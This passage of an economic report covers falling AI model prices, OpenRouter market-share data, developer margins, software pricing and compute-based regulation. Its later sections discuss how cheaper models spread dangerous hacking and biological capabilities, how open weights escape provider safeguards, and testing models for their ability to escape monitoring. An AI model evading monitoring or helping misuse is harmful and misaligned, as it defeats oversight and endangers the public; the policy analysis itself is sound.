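Switching to the stronger model raises the company's AI bill tenfold but halves its total cost. If the company kept the cheap model and the price fell 13-fold, it would save $923 a day, less than 1% of its total cost. Accuracy should therefore matter far more to such a firm than token prices, and its rising AI bill would be a sign of good management.

OpenAI found that in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, a researcher had to step in at least once. At Ord's rate of $120 per hour, ten minutes of an engineer's time costs $20, which is more than the cost of running one of Steinberger's agents for an hour at the faster speed.

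Spending records suggest that people still start and supervise most business use of AI. If agents ran around the clock, each day would account for about 14% of the week's tokens. Kharazian (2026) reported in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* that Sunday's share of tokens among Ramp's customers fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, almost the same as Sunday's share of ordinary card payments. Unsupervised use may still have grown. If total weekly tokens grew more than 1.6-fold over that period, Sunday use also grew, but more slowly than use during the rest of the week.

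## Market data on AI developers and software companies

Zhang and colleagues measured how quickly developers lose sales when customers switch to cheaper or better models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where buyers can change models by editing one line of code. They rebuilt the marketplace's weekly records from February 2024 to October 2026, mostly from archived web pages, and matched them with list prices and benchmark scores. The data cover 358 model versions from 41 developers.

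A model version is one set of trained parameters, which stays the same after release, so its answers are as good a year later as they were at launch. If its share of revenue falls, the reason must be its price, the quality of its service or the alternatives.

### How fast a new model loses its share

Zhang and colleagues count a version as "frontier" if its capability at launch was in the top tenth of the models on sale. Customers take a few weeks to adopt a new model, so the measurement starts in a version's fourth week. The median frontier version then followed this path:

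| Time since the fourth week | Share of revenue, compared with the fourth week |
|---|---|
| 12 weeks | 50% |
| 20 weeks | 25% |
| 1 year | about 4% |

The one-year figure is the least certain. Among the 28 frontier versions still on sale a year after launch, the median loss of share was 91% rather than 96%.

The pace also depends on the kind of work. Frontier versions lost half their share of programming tokens in nine weeks and half their share of role-play tokens in 29 weeks, while their share of translation tokens didn't fall. Programming makes up about half of the traffic that OpenRouter classifies, so the twelve-week figure describes coding tools better than it describes most other software.

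The clearest example is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which accounted for more than 80% of paid revenue on OpenRouter in early 2025. It lost three-quarters of that share within four weeks after Anthropic released the next version, although its price never changed.

### Few price cuts, many new models

Developers of closed models, which customers can't download, changed a version's list price in 4.8% of months. That is about once every 21 months, longer than the 16 months a version typically stays available.

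To find out who gained the lost share, Zhang and colleagues needed a yardstick. They used versions at least 26 weeks old whose prices hadn't changed, and assumed that these were as appealing as ever. If this group's combined share drops 5% in a week, the alternatives must have become more attractive by a corresponding amount, and the data show which models gained. For the 28 frontier versions, the first-year loss breaks down as follows:

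| Cause | Share of the loss |
|---|---|
| Newer models from rivals | 84% |
| Newer models from the same developer | 14% |
| Free, minor and unmatched models | 6% |
| Price changes on older models | 0% |
| The version's own price changes, which slowed the loss | −5% |
| Everything else | 1% |

The 95% interval for rivals' newer models runs from 63% to 112%, and the estimate drops to 53% if only versions at least a year old are counted. The timing of launches alone can't settle the matter. A version's share fell by about 23% in the four weeks after a comparable rival launch and by about 21% in periods without one. Such periods are very rare because a leading model faces a comparable launch more than once every two weeks.

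Developers may see little reason to cut an old model's price to keep its users. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a large advantage in capability (one standard deviation) increases a model's share about 15-fold, while halving its price increases its use only about 1.6-fold. By those estimates, halving the price would reduce the model's revenue by about a fifth.

The estimate of price sensitivity is weak, however, because it comes mostly from comparing different models rather than from price changes. It also implies that developers could earn more by charging more, which suggests that customers are more sensitive to price than estimated. At the top of the range Zhang and colleagues consider, halving the price would quadruple use and double revenue. A new, cheaper model has another advantage for the seller because customers who don't get around to switching keep paying the old price.

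The price data fit this account:

| Price on OpenRouter | Yearly change |
|---|---|
| A given level of capability (hedonic index) | −71% |
| Average price paid per token | −17% |
| Continuing models, each counting equally | −14% |
| Continuing models, weighted by use | +11% |

The last row is positive because Google and DeepSeek each raised a low introductory price on a popular model. New models likewise account for the whole fall in Zhu's index.

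The first two rows differ because buyers took most of the improvement as better models instead of lower prices. Capability that cost $100 at the start of a year cost $29 at the end, but the average price paid fell only from $100 to $83.

### A smaller share of a larger market

A model's market share can fall without its revenue falling. For example, a model that earns 10% of a $100 million market makes $10 million. If it earns 0.8% of a $1.25 billion market a year later, it still makes $10 million. OpenRouter's paid revenue grew about that fast, rising roughly twelvefold over a typical frontier version's first year, and the median version's revenue fell by only 8%.

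Few developers can count on revenue growing as fast as OpenRouter's. The total revenues of OpenAI and of Anthropic have each risen much more slowly, about three- to fourfold per year. Zhang and colleagues calculate that at those rates, a version's revenue would fall by 67% to 78% in its first year. At the 22% yearly growth implied by Ramp's October figures, it would fall by almost 90%.

A developer therefore has little time to recover the cost of a model. If the market grows about as fast as the large developers do, a version's lifetime revenue equals only six to eight months of sales at its fourth-week pace. At a gross margin (the share of revenue left after direct costs) of 60%, a model that cost $1 billion to develop must reach an annual sales rate of $2.6 billion to $3.1 billion within a month of launch to break even.

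Developers can survive a version's rapid loss of share because they reuse much of what they build, including data, methods and partly trained models, in the next version. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a developer whose release puts it ahead of its main competitors loses half of that lead in 12 to 17 months, compared with about 12 weeks for a single version to lose half its share.

Nicolas (2026), in *The moat is moot*, similarly accepts that individual models are commodities but argues that the companies making them are not, because what matters is which company stays ahead. The OpenRouter data support this for companies that keep releasing better models. A leading developer that stopped would lose about 87% of its share in a year, according to Zhang and colleagues' formula.

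### Large contracts

OpenRouter's customers are unusually free to switch developers. They pay list prices without long contracts, and many use several developers' models at once. The data doesn't include large companies that negotiate directly with OpenAI or Anthropic, or usage of the developers' own apps.

One of the two missing groups probably changes models faster than OpenRouter's buyers, and the other more slowly. A developer can switch all its chatbot's users to a new default model overnight, so the old version may lose users even faster than it does on OpenRouter. A bank that has tested one model for months is likely to take longer to switch.

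Large buyers aren't necessarily slow to switch models, because they save more when prices fall. Suppose testing a new model costs $50,000 and switching cuts the bill in half. A firm that spends $1 million a month recovers the cost in three days, while a firm that spends $10,000 a month needs ten months, by which time better models will have come out. A contract could still hold the larger firm back, for example if it has promised to spend a fixed amount with one developer. To know how secure the revenue from such contracts is, an analyst would need renewal rates and the discounts developers gave to win renewals, and marketplace data contain neither.

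### Pricing power and loyalty

Trade journalists read Epoch AI's report as bad news for AI developers. TechSpot suggested that falling costs could make it harder for developers to keep charging well above cost without losing customers. Martindale (2026) argued in *The price of AI is crashing* that vendor loyalty and subscriptions have limited appeal when prices can fall so fast.

Zhang and colleagues' main breakdown can't test loyalty because it assumes that a new model draws customers from all other models in proportion to their size, whoever made them. They ran a second breakdown that allows buyers to prefer staying with one developer. The estimated preference was 0.21, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.39, where 0 means no preference and values near 1 mean a very strong one. In this breakdown, a developer's own newer models account for about a third of a model version's loss, and rivals'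 models are still the main cause. Loyalty on OpenRouter is real but weak, which fits Martindale's view. OpenRouter doesn't sell chatbot subscriptions, so the data provide little evidence about loyalty among subscribers.

The evidence on pricing power differs between the best models and the rest. Prices for older levels of performance have fallen steeply. OpenAI's output price for GPT-6 Luna is less than half its price for GPT-5.6 Luna, even after the July cut to the older model's price.

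The most capable Claude models still cost about $2 to $4 for a standard task, compared with $0.04 to $0.50 for most leading Chinese models, according to Huxiu's *Rhodium报告：中国模型用户端更便宜、ARR估值更贵，收入规模仍远低于OpenAI与Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic nevertheless earns more than any other developer in the comparison below. The revenue figures come from Stewart. The margins are estimates from Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, as reported in Bianews' *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026).

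| Developer | Annualized revenue | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $65 billion | 65% |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | $1.8 billion | 26% |
| DeepSeek | $1.0 billion | 45% |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion | 18% |

A company that keeps 65% of its revenue after direct costs has pricing power. That margin may shrink, but as of 2026 the loss of pricing power at the top of the market is still a forecast.

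Chinese developers are also trying to charge more for better models. Zhipu launched GLM-5 at $3.20 per million output tokens, about an eighth of the price of Claude Opus 4.6. *GLM-5*, an article on the model's release, points out that this is still expensive compared with earlier versions. The journalist Zhu Yingli describes a splitting market, in which some Chinese developers have cut prices by as much as 99% while at least one is betting that customers will pay top prices for a leading model.

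### When anyone can sell the model

A developer that releases a model's weights (its trained parameters) competes with other companies selling the same model. IMD, a Swiss business school, argues that no vendor can charge much for a capability once customers can run an equivalent model on their own hardware.

张's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？* details an unusually clear case that Anson Ho and Cheryl Wu documented for Epoch AI. On August 26, 2026, Zhipu put GLM-5.3 Flash on OpenRouter at half price and released the weights the same day. Other hosts were selling it within hours, and by September 15 there were 26 of them, eight charging less than Zhipu. Zhipu's share of the model's tokens fell from 88% to 22% in 20 days. Total use of the model grew 17% over the same period, but Zhipu's daily token sales fell 70%.

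Ho and Wu estimate that DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models. It still keeps 70% to 80% of its revenue from selling V4 tokens after direct costs, because it runs the models very efficiently. Open weights have reduced DeepSeek's sales more than its profit on each sale.

Moonshot is trying to recover some of the money through its license. Companies that sell access to Kimi K3 and earn more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement, and Moonshot has reportedly asked the large American cloud providers for up to 30% of their revenue from the model. The plan may fail, since courts haven't settled whether anyone can hold copyright in a model's weights.

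### Tabarrok's case for the leading developers

Tabarrok draws a more optimistic conclusion from the same price fall. He argues that open models threaten the leading developers less than they seem to, because those developers' own models are also rapidly getting cheaper at any level of performance.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. The investor Tunguz lists MiniMax's M2.5 at $0.30 and $1.20, and DeepSeek's V3 at $0.14 and $0.28. In the RealityBench test, GPT-6 Luna was cheaper to run than recent low-cost models from Zhipu and DeepSeek. Customers who want a cheap model no longer have to leave OpenAI, although a low running cost doesn't show that the answers are equally good.

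By contrast, the top four American developers' share of token usage on OpenRouter fell from 64% in January 2025 to 23% in July 2026, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Chinese companies held all top five places on the marketplace at one point that July. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) put the price advantage of Chinese models at up to 50-fold.

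But the four American developers' token sales grew almost 40-fold over those 18 months, because the whole market grew fast. Tunguz finds that leading American models cost about seven times as much per input token as Chinese ones, so the four developers' share of revenue fell less than their share of tokens. If that ratio held for all tokens and every other model cost as much as the Chinese ones, their share of spending would have fallen from 93% to 68%, which is still a serious loss.

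Tabarrok's argument is stronger on keeping customers than on profits. OpenAI can keep a customer by matching a Chinese competitor's price, but it then receives only that price. Its cheap models may also draw customers away from its expensive ones. This seems to have happened in August, when some of Ramp's customers made cheaper models the default.

The argument also assumes that the leaders stay ahead. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, Zhipu's model of that name beat Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol on some benchmarks, with about a third as many parameters as Kimi K3. A developer can't charge a premium for its best model if an open model matches it. Revenue so far supports Tabarrok, since the six leading Chinese developers together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic.

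### Margins at software companies

Companies that build software on these models pay less as prices fall, but so do their competitors. Nicolo (2026) explains in *Something Is Changing in the Unit Economics of Software* that software companies have traditionally had gross margins of 75% to 85% because serving one more customer cost almost nothing. An AI feature adds a cost every time someone uses it.

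In a hypothetical example, a company charges each user $30 a month and spends $6 of that on hosting and other direct costs. It then adds an AI feature that each user uses 500 times a month.

| | Price | Direct cost | Gross margin | Gross profit per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adding AI | $30 | $6.00 | 80% | $24.00 |
| With AI, at 2 cents per request | $30 | $16.00 | 47% | $14.00 |
| A year later, requests 13 times cheaper | $30 | $6.77 | 77% | $23.23 |
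| The same, but users make ten times as many requests | $30 | $13.69 | 54% | $16.31 |
| The same as the third row, but rivals force a price cut | $20 | $6.77 | 66% | $13.23 |

Cheaper AI nearly restores the old margin if nothing else changes. In the last row, the company earns less from each user than it did when requests were expensive, even though its margin is higher. How much of the saving it keeps depends on how easily competitors can offer the same feature.

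MiniMax sells both apps and access to its models, so it provides some measured figures. 张 reports that in the first nine months of 2025, its apps had a gross margin of 4.7%, compared with 69.4% for its developer platform and business services. Only about 6% of the apps' users paid. Serving the free users cost money, an expense that would hardly have mattered for traditional software. MiniMax's apps include video generation and chat companions, so their margin is a poor guide to what a maker of accounting software should expect.

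### From seats to usage

Most business software companies have charged per seat, meaning a fixed fee for each person with an account. This works badly when an AI agent can do the work of many users through one account. Bessemer Venture Partners' *The AI pricing and monetization playbook* describes three alternatives, which differ in who pays if a task takes more tokens than expected.

| Method | The customer pays for | Who pays for extra tokens |
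|---|---|---|
| Seat | Each user | The software company |
| Consumption | Each call or token | The customer |
| Workflow | Each completed task | The software company |
| Outcome | Each successful result | The software company, which also pays for failures |

Large vendors are mixing these methods. Salesforce sells its Agentforce agents by credits, conversations, users or resolved cases, and monday.com now combines seats with AI credits, according to Frontier's *Salesforce and monday.com Shift AI Agent Pricing Beyond Seats* (2026). Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking software Jira, plans to start billing for most of its new usage charges on December 3, 2026. *AI agents are changing how businesses pay for software* (Nordqvist, 2026) lists charges for AI credits, steps in automated workflows and some customer requests that an agent resolves without human help.

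These announcements show what vendors plan to charge for. According to Ramp's figures, customers already pay this way for more than a third of the AI they buy inside other software.

Usage pricing protects a vendor's margin from heavy users, but it makes the customer's costs harder to predict, a complaint Tuvey (2026) makes in *Why consumption pricing is breaking SaaS procurement*. It also doesn't guarantee that customers benefit when AI gets cheaper. A vendor that sells credits at a fixed price keeps the whole saving unless it lowers the price or lets each credit buy more work. A customer signing a multiyear contract would do well to ask for price cuts or more work per credit as AI gets cheaper.

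### Choosing between cheap and expensive models

A software company can also protect its margin by routing, or sending easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to a better model. In the example above, if 400 of the 500 requests go to a model that costs 0.1 cents and the other 100 go to the 2-cent model, the AI bill falls from $10 to $2.40 per user. The gross margin rises from 47% to 72% without any fall in model prices.

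Nicolo warns that a company using a cheaper model may lose users to a competitor with a better product. Zhang and colleagues have some evidence on this from 277 applications that buy through OpenRouter. Applications that relied on older models grew slightly faster than the rest, so the data show no general penalty for upgrading slowly. But popular applications may upgrade later, and token growth isn't the same as growth in paying users.

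The same data suggest that a software company gains little by being first to use a better model. Applications that adopted a new frontier version typically had it among their ten most used models within a week of its arrival on OpenRouter. A company that attracts customers mainly by offering the newest model can therefore expect competitors to match it almost immediately. Its customers can buy the same model too, but there are only forecasts of how many will build their own tools instead of paying for software.

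## Arguments about the spread of capabilities and rules based on compute

Cheaper AI could give more people access to dangerous abilities. It could also weaken laws that decide whether a model needs oversight based on how much computing was used to train it. Both arguments rest mostly on theory and extrapolation. Researchers can measure what a model costs, but they have little data on who uses a dangerous ability at each price or how much harm follows.

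### Running costs and training costs

Epoch AI measured the cost of running a model. A compute threshold is a legal or policy trigger set at a given number of training operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers), so it depends on what went into making the model. Better chips and model designs reduce both costs, but either can also fall without the other. Two standard approximations help to show why:

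- training operations = 6 × active parameters × training tokens
- operations to run the model = 2 × active parameters × tokens processed

The first formula gives about 7.2 × 10²³ operations for Llama 3 8B, which Meta trained on far more text than usual. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, the same number of operations would have trained a 77-billion-parameter model. That model would have been more capable, but nearly ten times as expensive to run per token. Meta's choice therefore greatly reduced users' costs without changing the operation count a regulator would look at.

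Reasoning further separates the cost of training a model from the cost of using it. A model can solve harder problems without more training if it uses more compute to reason, so its abilities depend partly on how much the user spends.

A 13-fold yearly fall in running costs doesn't imply an equal fall in training costs. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that the training operations needed for a given level of capability fall about sixfold per year. Chips also get cheaper by a factor of 1.49 per year, so the cost of training to that level would fall about ninefold per year (6 × 1.49 = 8.9).

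Costs fell more slowly in older examples. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, report that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, roughly a fourfold fall per year. In 2022, the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3, which had cost at least $4.6 million to train two years earlier, for a tenth of the price, or about a threefold fall per year. Progress may have sped up since then, but the ninefold rate is only a rough guide because it combines two separate estimates.

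### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues model AI training in two steps. Chip prices determine how many operations a developer's money buys, and algorithms determine how good a model those operations produce. When chip prices fall or algorithms improve, more developers can afford a given level of performance, and each developer gets a better model for the same money. Pilz and colleagues call these the access effect and the performance effect.

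Suppose a new capability first appears in a model trained with 10²⁶ operations. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If H100s run at 40% of that speed and rent for $2 per hour each, the price DeepSeek assumed for its own chips, the training run costs about $140 million. The table applies the sixfold and ninefold rates to this example.

| Years after the capability appears | Operations needed | H100s for a three-month run | Cost of the run |
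|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 | $140 million |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5,400 | $16 million |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 890 | $1.7 million |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 150 | $190,000 |

A company with $1 billion to spend on training can get the capability immediately. A company with $10 million has to wait about 14 months, and a research group with $100,000 has to wait a little over three years. Meanwhile, the $1 billion company can train something much better, because it can still buy 100 times as many operations as the $10 million company.

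The value of that lead depends on the task. Pilz and colleagues point out that programs for reading handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a better one is hardly more useful and latecomers can catch up. But in stock trading, a tiny advantage over a competitor can be worth a great deal.

The table probably overstates how quickly capabilities spread to small developers, because it assumes that everyone has the same methods. Leading companies increasingly keep their methods secret, and some design their own chips. Some methods also work better in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a mixture-of-experts design improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. Leading companies have also raised their spending. GPT-4 reportedly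 cost up to $100 million to train, more than 20 times the estimate for GPT-3.

But few people who want a capability need to train a model. They can pay a provider for access or download an open-weight model, and a hostile government can steal the weights. For those who pay for access or download a model, the cost of running it, which Epoch AI measured, matters more than the cost of training it.

### A capability that costs $10,000 per use

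Suppose a model can do something dangerous, but only with so much reasoning that each use costs $10,000.

| Rate of decline | At first | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold per year | $10,000 | $770 | $59 |
| Starting faster, then slowing, as Epoch AI found | $10,000 | $270 | $29 |
| Fivefold per year, the low end of Gundlach and colleagues' range | $10,000 | $2,000 | $400 |

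At $10,000, governments and large companies can use the capability regularly, and a criminal group might pay for it if the target were valuable enough. At $770, small firms and small criminal groups can afford it. At $59, almost anyone with a bank card can try it.

A lower price also lets a group make more attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a group has $100,000. At first it can afford ten attempts, which gives it about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once. A year later it can afford 130, and its chance is 73%. After two years it can afford almost 1,700, and success is nearly certain. This assumes that attempts are independent and that the group can tell when one has worked. Hackers can often tell, but someone with a plan for a biological weapon can't easily check whether it would work.

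Price is only one obstacle to misuse. A provider can also refuse dangerous requests and close the accounts of customers who keep making them. These safeguards work only while the provider controls the model, and a developer can't take back weights it has released. If Tabarrok is right that leading developers' own models are also rapidly getting cheaper, fewer customers will need open models to save money, and more low-cost use will remain subject to safeguards. This would do little to stop people who choose open models to avoid those safeguards.

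Know-how and physical work also limit what people can do with a cheap answer. If a project needs $50,000 of laboratory work and one use of a model, and the price of that use falls from $10,000 to $59 in two years, the total cost falls by only 17%, from $60,000 to $50,059. Whoever runs the project still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. An attack on software may need none of these, so its cost can fall almost as fast as the model's price. The price trend is therefore a better guide to the spread of hacking than to the spread of biological weapons.

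Both arguments assume that the cost of dangerous capabilities falls as fast as the cost of answering exam questions. A small model that matches a larger one on GPQA Diamond may still fail at an attack with many steps, in which case the cost of dangerous capabilities would be falling more slowly.

### Expensive tests as a preview

In the May 2025 talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier (2025) argued that evaluators should pay for expensive tests now because they reveal what many people will soon be able to do cheaply. A low-budget test can miss abilities that a reasoning model already has. He thought thorough testing might cost millions of dollars per year.

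With the $10,000 capability, 1,000 trials would cost $10 million. If the price falls 13-fold per year, an evaluator who waited two years would pay only $59,000, but by then anyone could buy the same capability for $59. Testing earlier costs more but leaves time to prepare. At that rate, the price takes about 22 months to fall from $10,000 to $100, or about 16 months if it falls fastest at the beginning, as Epoch AI found.

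Cottier based his argument on Epoch AI's older estimate of a 9- to 900-fold yearly fall, and he was unsure how long such rates would last. His argument holds at the low end of that range, though the warning period would be longer.

Later tests by AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, support his claim about budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit on how much computing an agent may use changes its measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks it can solve, and how fast the best models seem to be improving. Earlier results that AISI published in March 2026 suggested that modest limits understate what models can do on cybersecurity tasks.

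A high-budget test gives a useful warning only if the ability it finds later becomes cheaper. An ability that depends on a very large model may stay expensive for years if nobody manages to shrink the model. Evaluators can't know in advance whether the price will fall, so they should repeat the test on cheaper models to see how quickly the ability spreads.

### How many agents the chips could run

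A low price per use doesn't guarantee that there are enough chips for everyone. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimated how many AI agents could run at once on the chips produced from 2025 through 2027. They started with expected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the part in shortest supply, and calculated how many GB300-class chips that memory could equip. They then multiplied the number of chips by the number of agents each could run.

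| | Agents running at once | Full-time workers with the same hours |
|---|---|---|
| Most capable models | 30–170 million | 140–720 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model | 1.9 billion | 8 billion |

The range for the most capable models comes from Stewart. Agents can work all 168 hours of the week, so each counts as roughly four people with 40-hour jobs. The comparison counts only hours worked, not speed or quality, and an agent may work faster than a person or do the job worse.

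These are estimates of capacity, and demand may turn out much lower. Li and Bye calculate that if only 20% of the computing served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. AI developers' revenue would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 even if it kept growing fivefold per year. Lower prices could close the gap. If prices were 13 times lower, the same agents would bring in $200 billion to $410 billion a year. Delays in building data centers could also keep some chips idle.

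The number of cheap agents matters most for the spread of capabilities. The same chips can run at least 11 times as many agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro as on the most capable models. Once models like DeepSeek V4 Pro have a dangerous ability, a shortage of chips is unlikely to keep it rare.

### Whether leaders' computing power buys defense

Pilz and colleagues argue that the companies with the most computing power will usually discover dangerous capabilities first and can warn governments, share information and build defenses before others catch up. For example, a leading developer could use its best model to find and fix weaknesses in common software before weaker models can exploit them.

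Even when attackers have an equally good model, defenders may be able to run more copies of it. At $59 per use, an attacker with $59,000 can make 1,000 attempts to find a flaw, while a software company with $59 million can make a million. The company then has to fix what it finds and get customers to install the update, which can take much longer than the search.

Leaders' computing power gives them less of a defensive advantage in biology. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very capable model may not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. They argue that governments may have to restrict the capability behind such threats before it spreads. The reply that leaders' computing power helps them defend against attacks is therefore strongest for software, where cheap models are also likely to help attackers soonest.

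Early data on misuse are limited but somewhat reassuring. In October 2026, Stewart linked to Epoch AI data on whether advancing cyber capabilities were affecting people's lives. The result, according to the page's web address, was "cyber incidents flat since Fable 5". Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, had been on sale for only part of the year. Victims may discover or report attacks months later, and there had been little time for the cost of matching Fable 5 to fall. The result is evidence against an immediate surge in attacks, but it doesn't show what happens when the same abilities cost a hundredth as much.

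### Compute thresholds in European and American law

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties, including testing and reporting serious incidents, on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, a model falls into this category if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes this if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations in total. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

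Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine developers, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) uses a training compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It requires developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents, and reserves some duties for those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Congress hasn't passed a federal equivalent. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that how California implements the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

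Rules based on a count of training operations have practical advantages. A developer can calculate the count before training starts, from the number of chips and the length of the run, but can test a model's abilities only once the model exists. A threshold of 10²⁵ operations also exempts almost everyone who works with AI, because a run of that size costs about $14 million on the assumptions used above, more than hobbyists and most university groups can afford. And training compute has been a reasonable rough guide to general ability. GPT-4, the first model known to pass 10²⁵ operations, had skills in mathematics and programming that earlier models lacked.

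Training compute is a poor guide to specialized abilities. Pilz and colleagues cite AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which took only about 10²⁰ operations to train, a hundred-thousandth of the EU threshold. Similar biological tools could one day help someone design a weapon.

### Capable models below the threshold

New information from Anthropic has made the case against a fixed threshold much stronger. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Some of these models advanced the state of the art, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reported. Kaplan credited rapid progress in algorithms.

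Kaplan said "most", so there may be exceptions. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) noted that the figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows initial training. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's largest models, such as Fable, may still have used more than 10²⁶ operations. The disclosure therefore shows that a 10²⁶ rule misses many very capable models, though the rule may still cover the most capable one.

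Anthropic's Sam McCandlish drew the same conclusion for policy. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (凤凰网, 2026), he said that because the rules relied on this threshold alone, they did not cover an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Since June, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs for large developers.

At Ho and colleagues' sixfold annual rate, a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need 10²⁵ after about 15 months. Anthropic's tenfold cut would therefore offset about 15 months of progress, and legislators would then face the same problem.

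David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a 10²⁵ threshold would burden smaller developers and could give richer ones an advantage. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his estimate that the leading models used about 10²⁷ operations, 100 times the threshold. If most Claude models used less than 10²⁶, they used less than ten times the threshold. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he believes the company trains its models more efficiently. A rule that covers only large developers, as Anthropic proposes, would spare the small companies Sacks is concerned about.

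In Europe, critics say the 10²⁵ threshold is already out of date. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission hadn't committed to doing so.

The same compute threshold can be outdated in Europe and an improvement in the United States because thresholds are used for two different purposes, and no single number can serve both for long. Legislators who worry about a particular dangerous ability need the threshold to fall, because developers can reach that ability with less and less computing. Those who want to supervise only the few most advanced models need it to rise as leading developers train larger ones.

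Some proposed international agreements would limit AI development by monitoring every group of chips large enough to train a dangerous model. backslashN worried that Anthropic's disclosure undermines these proposals, since developers need less computing than outsiders had assumed. In the table above, a training run that needs 32,000 H100s at first needs only 150 three years later, few enough to hide in an ordinary building. Another commenter concluded that a pause in development couldn't last as long as its supporters had hoped. Nesov was less alarmed, because the most dangerous capabilities may still take very large training runs. His rough guess was that matching Fable 5 with the newest methods would take about 10²⁶ operations.

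### Thresholds that fall over time

Legislators could make a compute threshold fall automatically each year. The EU can already change its threshold without passing a new law, because a clause reproduced in Springlex's *Article 51 Classification of general-purpose AI models* lets the Commission amend it as technology develops.

To keep covering the same level of ability, a threshold of 10²⁶ would have to fall sixfold per year. After three years it would apply to training runs that cost about $190,000, and regulators would have to supervise many universities and small companies. If progress were actually threefold per year, the threshold would also be eight times too low by then. A falling threshold can therefore extend the useful life of a rule by a year or two, but it can't keep a widely available capability under supervision indefinitely.

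### Tests of what a model can do

Regulators could instead assess models' abilities directly. A confidential draft bill from Anthropic would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Such a rule would apply equally to models trained with 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations.

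It would also require someone to predict the damage. Cottier's argument and AISI's results show how easily a cheap test can miss an ability, and Pilz and colleagues warn that developers may discover some dangers only after release. Regulators could use a low compute threshold to choose which models to test, then use the results to decide which ones need stricter rules. A small developer would then pay for a test rather than take on the full set of duties.

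OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. Developers would agree not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but showed why loss isn't sufficient. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, yet Radar Digital reports that they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than OpenAI's o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149.

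The difference came largely from reinforcement learning, which improves a model's abilities after pretraining. A limit on loss alone could push developers to use more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks might create new safety risks. Anthropic would combine several measures, including tests of the finished model and of its ability to escape monitoring.

### Rules for companies

A law can also apply to a developer as a whole, whatever the size of its models. A company would then stay under supervision even if it trained its best model with fewer operations than the year before. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that leading developers report how much of their research AI does, how well people oversee their agents and how they divide their computing power. Anthropic also plans to let independent evaluators see its internal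 systems and data.

Company-based rules suit dangers that appear first at the largest companies, including any that arise before a model goes on sale. They do little about the access effect. A small company that reproduces a dangerous capability two years later may have too little revenue to be covered. If it releases the weights, supervising the original developer no longer contains the risk. Company-based rules would therefore work best before a capability spreads, when Pilz and colleagues think oversight of the largest developers can address the most severe risks.

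### Oversight of large-scale inference

Pilz and colleagues also suggest that governments monitor large deployments and step in quickly when models cause harm. Cloud companies could report customers who run unusually large numbers of agents, regardless of where the model came from or how little training it needed.

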